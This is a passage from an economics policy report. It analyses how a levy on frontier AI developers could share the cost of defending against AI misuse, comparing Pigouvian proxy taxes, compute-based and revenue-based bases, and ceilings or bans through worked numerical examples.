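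This difficulty comes from the overlap, so it mainly affects capability-driven burdens. If A's users make $30 million of spending on scam prevention necessary and B's separate users make another $10 million necessary, the total is $40 million, and every rule in the table except equal shares would charge A $30 million and B $10 million.

Calculating the Shapley value also requires figures that nobody can observe, such as what defenders would have spent if A's model had never existed. With two developers, the calculation takes three cost estimates, for A alone, B alone and both together. With ten, it takes 1,023, one for every possible combination. Each developer would have a reason to dispute the estimates that raised its bill.

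## How well can a charge on a proxy correct harm?

Nobody can observe every figure needed to divide defensive costs exactly, so an authority will have to charge for something it can count. Corrective levies follow a rule set out in 1920 by Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, that the charge on each unit of an activity should equal the harm it does to other people. Suppose each tonne of soot from a factory does $50 of damage to the neighbours. If the charge is $50 a tonne, the owner will cut every tonne that costs less than $50 to avoid and pay for the rest. The authority needs to know the damage, but not what it would cost the factory to burn cleaner coal. If a tonne of soot from one chimney does more damage than a tonne from another, the authority needs a separate rate for each chimney.

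### One rate for unequal harms

Often the authority can set only one rate. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out what that rate should be when people pay the same price but do different amounts of harm:

t = Σ(bᵢ × eᵢ) ÷ Σbᵢ

Here t is the charge per unit, and i labels each source of harm. The harm that one unit from source i does to others is eᵢ, and source i cuts back by bᵢ units when the charge rises by $1. Σ means the sum over all sources. The best single charge is therefore an average of the harms, weighted by how much each source responds to price.

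This is because a charge does good only by changing what people do. When it rises slightly, source i gives up some units. Each unit given up spares other people eᵢ of harm, but the buyer loses about t in benefit, because a buyer who gives up a unit over a tiny price rise valued it at little more than its price. The charge is right when these gains and losses cancel out across all the sources, and rearranging that condition gives the formula. A source that doesn't respond to the price has a weight of zero, however harmful it is.

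Suppose Developer A's service does $1 of harm per unit and Developer B's does $9. Each $1 increase in the charge reduces A's sales by 3 units and B's by 1 unit. The best single charge is (3 × $1 + 1 × $9) ÷ (3 + 1) = $3, not the simple average of $5.

If demand is linear, each extra dollar of charge reduces a source's sales by the same number of units, b. The loss from charging that source t per unit when its harm is e per unit is then ½ × b × (e − t)². At a charge of $3, B pays $6 too little per unit, so it sells 6 units too many. These units cost society between almost nothing and $6 more than they are worth to their buyers, so the loss averages $3 per unit and totals $18. A pays $2 too much per unit, which prevents 6 worthwhile sales at an average loss of $1, or $6 in total.

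| Charge per unit | Loss from A | Loss from B | Total loss | Share of the original loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 | $40.50 | $42 | 0% |
| $3 for both | $6 | $18 | $24 | 43% |
| $5 for both | $24 | $8 | $32 | 24% |
| $1 for A, $9 for B | $0 | $0 | $0 | 100% |

Even the best single charge recovers only 18 of the 42. It raises the loss in A's market from $1.50 to $6, because a levy that is right on average overcharges A, the low-risk firm.

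The result depends heavily on who responds. If B's customers were the ones who cut back by 3 units and A's by 1, the best charge would be $7 and it would recover 80% of the loss. Something similar happens with cars. In *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, Knittel and Sandler found that drivers of dirtier vehicles reduce their mileage more when fuel prices rise, which made the health benefits of a fuel tax roughly 90% greater than they would have been without that link. Fuel was still a poor proxy for local air pollution, because two cars can burn the same amount of fuel and emit very different amounts of carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. In the published version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (2018), Knittel and Sandler found that the best uniform tax recovered less than a third of the loss.

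By contrast, Griffith, O'Connell and Smith, writing for VoxEU, estimated that a 1% rise in all alcohol prices reduces intake by only 0.7% in the heaviest-drinking British households, compared with more than 2% in the lightest. AI misuse is probably closer to alcohol in this respect. A fraudster who makes thousands of dollars with a $20 subscription would hardly notice paying $21, but a student might cancel. If harmful users do respond less to price than others, the best flat charge on use would be lower than the average harm and would achieve rather little.

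Diamond's formula also fails when the harm affects demand. A toll on a congested road clears some space, which may draw back drivers who don't mind the toll but hate queues. If those drivers also cause the most congestion, the best toll is lower than the formula implies.

### Measuring how good a proxy is

A levy can vary with a feature that an official can measure, such as a car's fuel economy, rather than charge everyone the same. In *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020) showed how to judge such a feature with an ordinary regression, which fits a straight line to each product's true harm per unit plotted against the taxed feature. The line's R-squared, from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in harm that the feature accounts for. Under certain conditions, it is also the share of the possible welfare gain that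 the best tax on that feature achieves.

The conditions are strict:

- The harm is the only market failure, and the market is perfectly competitive.
- Each product's harm per unit stays the same whatever the tax, and no products enter, leave or change.
- Demand and supply are linear over the relevant range.
- A product's tax error, the gap between its tax and its harm, is unrelated to how strongly its sales respond to its own price.
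- Close substitutes do not tend to have more similar tax errors, or more different ones, than other pairs of products.

The gain is measured against a uniform tax equal to the average harm, not against having no tax. That uniform tax corresponds to an R-squared of 0, and charging every product exactly its own harm corresponds to an R-squared of 1. The 43% in the example above is therefore not an R-squared, because it compares a uniform charge with no charge.

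Four invented models show how much the starting point matters. They cause $4, $2, $8 and $6 of harm per unit, and they score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some proxy. Each dollar of charge on a model reduces its sales by one unit, and customers do not switch between models.

| Charge | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| Uniform, at the average harm | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $10 |
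| Best line through the proxy | $3.20 | $4.40 | $5.60 | $6.80 | $6.40 |
| Exact harm | $4 | $2 | $8 | $6 | $0 |

A levy on the proxy removes $3.60 of the $10 loss left by the uniform charge, so the proxy's R-squared is 0.36. Compared with no charge, the levy removes 89% of the loss. Most of that reduction comes from setting the average charge correctly, which requires a good estimate of total harm but no proxy. A feature with a low R-squared distinguishes poorly between products, but a levy on it can still remove much of the loss.

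Jacobsen and colleagues found both good and bad proxies among the rules for cars. American fuel-economy standards still use a laboratory test from 1978, which had become noticeably inaccurate by 2008, when the government introduced a better one for consumer labels. Yet the old ratings captured more than 95% of the gain available from the new ones, because the errors that remained after the regulator corrected for the general bias were small.

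A much larger problem was that the standards ignore how far people drive each model before scrapping it. Cars with identical ratings can have very different lifetime emissions. When the researchers compared fuel economy with lifetime carbon emissions, the R-squared was 0.29, and they concluded that rules based on fuel economy alone recover only about a quarter to a third of the gain from rules that also account for lifetime. AI poses a similar problem, because an authority can test a model at release but can only guess how long people will use it and for what.

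Calculating an R-squared requires data on harm, and random errors in those data make a proxy look worse than it is. If half the variation in the harm estimates were noise, a proxy with a true R-squared of 0.6 would appear to have an R-squared of 0.3. For AI, the errors may not be random. If experts rate a model as dangerous partly because it is large, size will seem to be a better guide to danger than it is.

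### Taxing something nearby

When one product is a bad target for a tax, a related one may be better. A city that can't charge for driving at rush hour can tax parking or subsidise trains. In *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, Green and Sheshinski (1976) showed that even when the government can tax the harmful product, the best policy may be to tax or subsidise only its substitutes and complements. They also listed cases in which the traditional advice holds and only the harmful product should be taxed.

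Alcohol taxes use a version of this idea, because people who do more harm tend to buy different drinks. Frequent binge drinkers make up 7% of Americans but account for about 75% of the costs of excessive drinking. Shops can't charge these drinkers a special price, but in Britain heavy drinkers prefer stronger products, so a higher tax rate on strong spirits falls mostly on them. Griffith and her co-authors calculated that separate rates for 18 types of alcohol would close about half the gap between the current UK system and an ideal one in which each drinker paid for their own harm.

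An AI levy could do the same if attackers and ordinary customers bought different things. A higher rate on tools that search software for flaws would fall on a narrower group than a charge on every chatbot subscription. But it would also fall on defenders, such as the researchers who found the PHP flaws.

### Rising rates, ceilings and bans

A charge can also vary with the amount someone uses. *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities* (Kang, 2024) works out when this is better than a flat rate. The best charge on an extra unit is generally the average harm per unit among people who want about that much. If heavy users do less harm per unit than light users, the rate should fall as use rises. If they do more, it should rise. If harm per unit is unrelated to how much people want, a flat rate is best.

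A charge can correct harm only up to a point. No price schedule can make the keenest buyers buy less than everyone else, because they can always buy the same amount as people who want less. If harm rises steeply enough with demand, the best available policy is a ceiling on use that holds the keenest buyers to the same amount as the next group.

In the extreme case, the best policy is a ban. Suppose access to a hacking model costs nothing to supply. Legitimate users each value it at $20 and do no harm, while attackers each value it at $50 and do $200 of harm. Any price high enough to deter the attackers would also deter every legitimate user. If one user in ten is an attacker, the average user gains $23 and does $20 of harm, so access should stay open. If one in five is an attacker, the average gain is $26 and the average harm is $40, so a ban is better.

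Kang's exact condition for a ban to be best is that, for every possible cutoff, people with demand above it would on average harm society at least as much as they would benefit from their first unit. The same reasoning in reverse can justify a mandate for things that protect others, such as vaccines. A developer that checks who its customers are can do better than either a price or a ban, because it can turn away attackers and keep the rest.

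The gains from a more elaborate schedule can be modest. Kang applied the method to a tax on miles driven in California, using Knittel and Sandler's estimates for 1998 to 2008. The best possible schedule reduced the loss remaining under the best flat rate per mile by an average of 9.5%, and a simple two-rate version reduced it by 3.5%. A schedule can account for differences in pollution only to the extent that they are related to mileage, and much of the difference between clean and dirty cars is not.

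These calculations assume that the regulator knows how harm varies with demand. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Kang (2026) considered a regulator who knows the average harm and the pattern of demand, but not whether heavy users do more harm per unit than light ones. The policy with the best worst-case result is a ceiling on use with no charge below it, because all the harm might come from the heaviest users. A flat tax equal to the average harm is best only if the regulator knows that heavier users tend to do less harm per unit.

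This is a cautious standard, and a government that cared about likely outcomes as well as the worst one might still prefer a tax. A ceiling also raises no money for a hospital's security team. Governments should probably use a levy and access rules together. *Externality-correcting Taxes and Regulation* (2009) shows that the best tax to combine with regulation depends on how strict the regulation is. If access rules later made a model much safer, a levy set beforehand would probably be too high.

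### Applying the results to AI developers

A levy on frontier AI would have perhaps five or ten payers, whereas cars and alcohol have millions of buyers and decades of data, so it would be hard even to tell whether a proxy works. If a proxy had no connection with harm, its R-squared across n developers would still be 1 ÷ (n − 1) on average, by chance. With five developers, that is 0.25, close to the 0.29 for fuel economy. With four, it is 0.33, so the 0.36 in the example above would be almost no evidence that the proxy is related to harm.

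Frontier AI also has few sellers, which breaks the assumption of perfect competition. A developer with little competition may already charge more and sell less than it would in a competitive market, so a levy equal to the full cost of the harm could reduce use too much. Customers may also switch to a model with no levy, such as an open-weight one they run themselves. If that model has weaker safeguards, the levy could increase the harm.

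Capability-driven burdens are also hard to correct with one charge because they don't grow with each unit sold. The hacking model in the previous section had 20,000 users, a capability-driven cost of $100 million and a reach-driven cost of $1 per user. Spreading the whole cost over the users would mean charging each about $5,000, which would drive away people who add only $1 to the total. Charging $1 would match the cost each user adds, but it would raise only $20,000 and give the developer little reason to reconsider releasing the model. Pigou's rule has to apply to both the release and each additional user, and a single rate on a single base can't charge about $100 million for the first and $1 for the second.

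Some of the harm is also impossible to estimate well. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Experience won't show which estimate is right, because in either case a decade would most likely pass without a disaster. The loss from a mistaken charge grows with the square of the error, so a charge that is wrong by $900 million causes 81 times as much loss as one that is wrong by $100 million.

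Baumol and Oates (1971) proposed a way to set a charge when harm can't be measured. The government picks a somewhat arbitrary standard, such as a minimum level of oxygen in a river for 99% of the time, and then charges polluters enough to meet it. This could work for scams, because banks can count fraudulent payments and the government could raise the charge until the count fell to a chosen level. It would not work for engineered pathogens, because nobody can measure the remaining risk, and waiting for an outbreak to show that the charge was too low would defeat the purpose.

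### What happens once developers pay

A correlation measured before a levy exists may not hold once the levy is in place. England taxed houses by their number of windows from 1696 because rich people tended to have more windows, and some owners responded by bricking theirs up, which made windows a worse guide to wealth. Economists often call this Goodhart's law: a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. Jacobsen and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that each product's harm stays fixed and that nobody redesigns anything, but frontier developers redesign their models every few months.

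Suppose two developers each create a burden of $100 million and each score 10 units on the proxy, so the authority charges $10 million a unit. One of them finds a cheap way to lower its score to 6 units without making its model any safer. It now pays $60 million, while its competitor still pays $100 million for the same burden. If both scores had fallen to 6, the authority could have restored the original payments by raising the rate to about $16.7 million a unit. Raising the rate can therefore correct for manipulation only if all developers do it equally. Some may well be better at it than others, for example at training more efficiently or at keeping a model just below a threshold.

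A charge on a proxy can also fail in the opposite way, when a developer makes its model safer but pays no less. A tax per tonne of steel, for example, gives a factory a reason to make less steel but no reason to fit a filter. *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry is not a Tax on Pollution* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 1999) reviewed environmental taxes and found few, if any, that were truly taxes on pollution. This may be the more serious flaw for AI, since better safeguards could greatly reduce some burdens while people kept using the models.

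### Sharing a bill with a weak proxy

A defender of simple levies can reply that most of these objections apply to levies meant to correct harm, whereas a cost-sharing levy only has to divide a bill acceptably. Without such a levy, taxpayers and victims usually pay the whole bill.

If people use the four invented models equally and the total burden is $100 million, the models' shares of that burden are $20 million, $10 million, $40 million and $30 million. A levy in proportion to the proxy would charge their developers $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million. Every bill is wrong by $10 million, but $80 million of the $100 million still falls on the developer that caused it, whereas none would if hospitals and banks paid for their own defences.

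The reply is good but proves less than it seems to, because charging each developer $25 million would also allocate $80 million correctly, without measuring anything. A proxy that can't beat an equal split isn't worth the cost of auditing it. The example favors equal shares because its models differ only fourfold. An equal split would do much worse if one developer created 50 times the burden of another.

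The size of the levy also matters, because even a cost-sharing levy rewards a developer for shrinking its base. New York's assessment will divide roughly $10 million among a few very large companies. None of them is likely to redesign a model to save $2 million, so the correlation between base and burden should last longer than it would under a larger levy. If a levy raised a few billion dollars a year, enough to pay for a significant share of national defences, a developer could save enough to justify redesigning a model.

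## Does training compute track the burden?

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which AI models need scrutiny, so it is an obvious candidate for a levy base. If a levy charged $1 million for every 10^24 operations, a developer that used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model would owe $300 million. Whether that bill is fair depends on how reliably anyone can count the operations and how closely the count follows the cost of defence.

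### Counting the operations

There are two ways to estimate a model's training compute. The first starts from its design. For a language model, a good approximation is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10^24 training operations and a levy of $3.8 million.

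The second method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data, so an auditor also needs to know what fraction of the rated speed they achieved. At 40%, the figure falls to about 7.5 × 10^19.

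When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for counting training compute, but they thought the details hardly mattered for a threshold. The compute used to train the largest models was growing fourfold a year, so an error of a factor of two equaled only six months of growth. If a levy charges per operation, however, overcounting by a factor of two doubles the developer's bill.

Errors could be much larger for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no policy explained how to count them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time. With its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations (a $3.3 million levy) for the parameters in use and 6 × 10^25 (a $60 million levy) for all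 of them. The smaller operation count is closer to the work the chips did, but a statute would have to specify it.

A statute would also have to specify which stages of training count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Later stages usually added about 1% to the total compute, and they knew of only one model, a small one for robotics, where the addition exceeded 14%. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, so a levy on pre-training alone would miss a growing part of training compute. By contrast, recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts everything done before release to improve a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and generating synthetic training data.

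### A threshold asks less of the proxy

The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 in their frontier laws, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. New York also uses compute to help select who pays its assessment, but no law charges developers a set amount per operation.

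A threshold only has to put each model on the correct side of a line. Models that took 3 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations are both above a 10^26 threshold, but their levies would differ by $100 million.

Mistakes also do less harm when compute triggers a duty such as registration than when it sets a levy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for such duties because the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork, but calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before governments use them for substantive restrictions. The EU even lets a developer argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest a general rule that cruder proxies should trigger cheaper and less final requirements, whereas a $300 million bill is expensive and hard to correct later.

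### The case for compute

One advantage of compute over revenue, users or incidents is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Large runs tie up thousands of chips for months, so companies plan them carefully. An authority could therefore collect the levy before release and have defences ready in time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, which is why they use compute in the meantime.

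It is also hard for a developer, such as a university department, to spend a large amount on computing by accident. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million.

Outsiders can check some of the count. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or model design. Belfield also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. But if a developer owns its data centres, no independent company has these usage records. For rented chips, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that proposed identity checks on cloud customers would have applied only above a compute threshold. A developer could stay below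 the threshold by renting from several companies.

Training compute correlates with general capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, the size of its errors in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on useful tasks, which in turn tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that none of these links is perfect and that compute is therefore a "very crude proxy" for risk.

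Each imperfect link between compute and the defensive burden weakens the overall correlation. Suppose the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and burden are each 0.8 (reversing the sign of loss, since lower is better). If these variables are related only through this chain, the correlation between compute and burden is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The R-squared is 0.26, slightly below the 0.29 for fuel economy and lifetime emissions.

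### Efficiency lowers the bill for the same ability

Better training methods, cleaner data and better model designs keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Estimates of the pace are very uncertain, but a range of about three to six times a year is reasonable. Here is what the levy would charge for an ability that first takes 3 × 10^26 operations:

| Years after the first model | Levy if efficiency improves 3× a year | Levy if efficiency improves 6× a year |
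|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300m | $300m |
| 1 | $100m | $50m |
| 2 | $33m | $8m |
| 3 | $11m | $1.4m |

A hospital's security bill would not fall like this just because attackers' models had become cheaper to train. A lower charge for later developers can be justified if defences are already in place and those developers add little to the burden, but the discount applies however much they add. An open-weight developer that matched the leader four to seven months later, the lag AISI found on cyber tasks, would owe about $105 million to $208 million. It would get that discount even if the leader had kept its model behind strong safeguards and the follower's downloadable model caused most of the damage.

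An authority could raise the rate each year to compensate, but it would need to know how quickly training efficiency was improving. If it assumed a threefold improvement each year and charged $9 million per 10^24 operations after two years, a developer whose efficiency had improved sixfold a year would owe $75 million, and one whose efficiency had not improved would owe $2.7 billion.

Efficiency matters less for a cost-sharing levy if all developers improve at the same rate, because their shares stay the same, but the rates will usually differ. If two developers train equally capable models with 3 × 10^26 and 1 × 10^26 operations, the first would pay $75 million of a $100 million budget and the second $25 million. The levy would also reward research into efficiency, which makes dangerous abilities affordable to smaller groups once the methods spread.

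"Effective compute" tries to account for improvements in training methods by counting how many operations a model would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. Someone has to choose the test that measures performance, and developers can deliberately make their models do badly on it. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

### Abilities that arrive without much training

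A model can also do better on hard problems by using more compute when it answers, for example to reason at length or to make many attempts and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can replace about 100 times as much training. A developer might therefore get the performance of the $300 million model from one that owes $3 million.

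The cost of each answer rises accordingly, and Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that this would suit a mass-market product. The extra cost may be worth it to an attacker looking for one valuable flaw. The successful attacks on AISI's simulated company network typically cost a few hundred dollars. Longer runs also have limits, since a weak model's answers eventually stop improving. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that raising those limits takes substantial research, but still considers the technique a threat to the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Adding inference compute to the training total is awkward, because the result would then depend on how customers use the model.

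Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, also breaks the link between training compute and the burden. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it saves from 60% of training compute to a factor of 50, and they use a factor of ten as a working figure. The developer of the stronger model did the expensive training, perhaps years earlier.

Specialised models may be the cheapest dangerous models to train. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology, such as those for predicting protein structure, need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. A tool trained with 10^24 operations would owe $1 million, while the UK alone has committed £165 million to detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures. But a higher rate for biology would not necessarily work. The 2023 executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations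 for models trained mainly on biological data. Hooker notes that one model soon exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Data quality seems to matter more than compute in this field.

### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Hooker's essay is the best-known attack on compute thresholds. She ran the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. She argued that the link between compute and risk was too unstable to support any fixed threshold, and that nobody had explained why the EU chose 10^25 or the US 10^26. Her main evidence was the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B.

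This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fifth of Falcon's total. This is still a large reduction for two models released only about seven months apart. If efficiency improved three to six times a year, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of only two or three in that time.

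Hooker's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that two models can use the same amount of compute when only one has had safety training, so counting operations can't distinguish them.

Heim and Koessler agree with much of this. In a revised version of their paper, they replied that Hooker had overlooked what thresholds are for. They argued that compute should be a first filter that picks out the few models worth examining, and that tests should then decide what the developer must do. Tests are slow, costly and easy to manipulate, so a regulator can't run them on every model, and a filter does little damage if it also selects a few harmless ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued similarly that new dangers would probably appear first in the models with the most compute.

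Hooker's forecast has held up better since 2024 than her conclusion. Heim and Koessler expected techniques applied after pre-training to bring only gradual gains, but reasoning models made those techniques central within months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists efficiency, inference and distillation as reasons why thresholds erode. Yet legislators kept the thresholds and added other criteria, as New York did when it replaced compute spending with revenue. Compute is still used as a filter, but its defenders never proposed it as a way to measure how much harm one model does compared with another, which a levy base must do.

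### Four ways to shrink the count

At $1 million per 10^24 operations, the levy on a 10^26 run would be $100 million, which is more than the $70 million price of the computing in 2024. Chip performance per dollar roughly doubles every two years, so the levy would soon be several times the cost of the computing. Most companies would look for ways to reduce a bill that large.

| Way to pay less | Counting rule | What enforcement needs |
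|---|---|---|
| Split one training run into several | Add up every operation that went into the final model | Records for all earlier versions |
| Relabel training as experiments or data generation | Charge all computing for model development | Access to workload logs, and staff who can interpret them |
| Buy or distil someone else's model | Add part of the original model's compute | Proof of where models and training data came from |
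| Train abroad | Charge worldwide compute when the model enters the market | Foreign records, and someone to bill |

Splitting training into several runs is the easiest form of avoidance to stop. In a proposal written for an AI governance hackathon, Sammet and Wale proposed a linear tax on a model's parameters and training data, so that training in ten stages is taxed the same as training in one. An exemption for small runs would reward splitting again. If every run had a free allowance of 10^25 operations, a developer could split its training into 30 runs of exactly that size and avoid the whole $300 million. The allowance should apply to the finished model or to the developer's yearly total.

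Further training by another company is harder to handle. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one website at the end of 2024, so auditing them all would be impractical. They suggest counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute, roughly the point where general performance detectably improves. That works for a threshold, but in a levy it would create a sudden jump in the amount owed. For a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company would owe nothing for fine-tuning just below the 15% line and $45 million just above it. Exempting a fixed amount of fine-tuning compute and charging only for the excess would avoid the jump.

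Relabelling is a bigger problem because so much development happens outside the final training run. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. A levy on finished models would cover only part of that. Cloud companies can distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), but synthetic data generation looks the same to them as answering customers' questions. The EU's definition includes synthetic data, so its regulator has to rely largely on what developers declare.

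For distilled models, Pistillo and Villalobos propose either covering any model whose teacher was above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold. Neither is easy to turn into a charge. If a student model takes 2 × 10^25 operations and its teacher took 3 × 10^26, the student's developer would owe $20 million for its own compute, $200 million with a tenfold multiplier, or $320 million with the teacher's compute included. If the teacher's developer has already paid $300 million, including the teacher's compute charges for the same training twice, and 50 students would add another $15 billion in charges for it. Distillation is also hard to prove when chatbot text is all over the web. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the EU can instead use tests to classify a distilled model as high-impact, an option that a levy on operations lacks.

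Developers can't avoid the charge by training abroad if it applies regardless of where they trained the model, as the threshold in New York's law does. The US could also require American cloud companies to report large jobs in their foreign data centres. These measures would still not reach a foreign developer that releases weights online and has no office, customers or assets in the US.

### Annual compute, chips and moving thresholds

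Charging for a developer's total compute each year would remove most arguments about which operations belong to which model. Splitting a run would not reduce the levy, and failed experiments would count towards it. But the levy would depend on that year's research, while the burden comes from models already in circulation. A company that released a dangerous open-weight model and then stopped training would pay nothing in later years. If the total included inference, the levy would also be partly a charge on use.

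Chips are even easier to count. An authority could charge each owner by the combined speed of its chips, regardless of how they were used. Cloud companies would pay for capacity rented to banks and film studios and pass the cost on to them. An owner would owe as much for an idle chip as for one training a hacking model. This is a simple way to raise money from the industry, but the charge would barely track the burden.

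A threshold that moves with the frontier is more promising, at least for choosing who pays. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold meant for a handful of companies would then cover many more. Heim and Koessler mention setting the line at a tenth of the largest model's compute. Hooker prefers to examine the top 5–10% of models on an index of several measures.

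It isn't obvious which way the line should move. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, because a given number of operations produces a more capable model. Cheaper chips and the growing number of developers are reasons to raise it. A relative line set at one-tenth of the frontier would exempt every model below 10^27 operations if the frontier reached 10^28. That would include the model whose developer paid $300 million, even if hospitals still had to defend against it. A single developer could also push all its competitors below the line by training a large enough model, though it would then have to pay the whole levy.

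One commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal saw this as an advantage. The commenter argued that the first company to reach a new level creates most of the extra risk, so the charge should depend on a model's size relative to the best existing one. This resembles charging by order of arrival. It suits a corrective levy on the leader but undercharges a follower that releases its weights.

### Who would pay too much?

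Developers of today's scientific models would mostly owe very little. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, on 32 chips for about four weeks. Even if the chips ran at full speed the whole time, that is roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, or a levy of about $20,000. Future weather or materials models could be much larger without helping anyone attack a hospital, yet under a levy on operations their developers would owe as much as developers of chatbots of the same size. An exemption for narrow scientific models would help, but it would have to leave out the biology tools that cause concern.

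A charge on chips would affect scientific computing sooner. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second can perform about 3 × 10^25 in a year, so at the same rate its operator would pay $30 million a year for its capacity, even if it only ran climate simulations.

A levy on training compute would also charge developers more for supporting extra languages, though languages are not themselves a danger. Hooker points out that each added language tends to require more compute, so a model that serves 100 languages could need more compute to train than an equally capable one in English. Cohere has an interest in this argument because it develops multilingual models, but the argument is sound.

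The charge would also fall on safety work. If safety training added 1% to a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, it would add $3 million to the levy even though it would reduce the burden. An annual charge would apply to safety research too. In Gan's model, a developer devotes 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. One dollar in every 11 raised by a levy on all research compute would therefore come from safety research. The levy would also make research more expensive relative to serving customers, so the developer might do less of both kinds of research.

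Exempting safety research would give developers a reason to call more of their work safety research. Gan notes that safety and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, and that legitimate safety work can improve capabilities. It may be simpler to tax both and return some of the money as safety grants. The economist Charles Jones has similarly asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. If the levy took $9 million from a developer's safety team and paid for $30 million of independent safety research, there would be more safety research overall unless the developer cut its own by a total of $30 million or more.

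## What does a charge on revenue capture, and what escapes it?

Revenue is easier to audit than training compute because companies already keep accounts for investors and tax officials, and nobody has to decide whether an experiment was safety research. Legislators still have to specify whose revenue counts, from which products and from which country, and those choices can shift most of the levy from one developer to another.

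### Four possible bases

Group revenue is everything a company and its affiliates earn from outside customers, whether or not AI is involved. New York uses it for its $500 million threshold. AI revenue is the part of group revenue that comes from selling models or products built on them. National revenue is the part earned from customers in the country that charges the levy. Profit is revenue minus costs.

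Suppose three developers must together pay a levy of $100 million. The first is a laboratory that sells only AI. The second is a conglomerate that sells some AI subscriptions but uses its models mainly to improve its search engine and advertising. The third gives its model weights away and earns a little from hosting and support.

| Base | Laboratory | Conglomerate | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
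| Group revenue | $20bn, pays $10m | $179bn, pays $89.5m | $1bn, pays $0.5m |
| AI revenue | $20bn, pays $80m | $4bn, pays $16m | $1bn, pays $4m |
| National AI revenue | $6bn, pays $75m | $1.8bn, pays $22.5m | $0.2bn, pays $2.5m |
| Profit | Loss of $5bn, pays nothing | $50bn, pays $100m | Loss of $0.5bn, pays nothing |

A levy on group revenue charges the conglomerate for advertising it would have sold without any AI, while a levy on AI revenue misses the AI inside a search engine that nobody pays to use. The open-weight developer never owes more than $4 million, however much hospitals spend defending themselves against its model. A levy could instead charge the companies that host the same weights, which may earn far more than the developer does, but an attacker who runs the model on his own machine produces no AI revenue for anyone.

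### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

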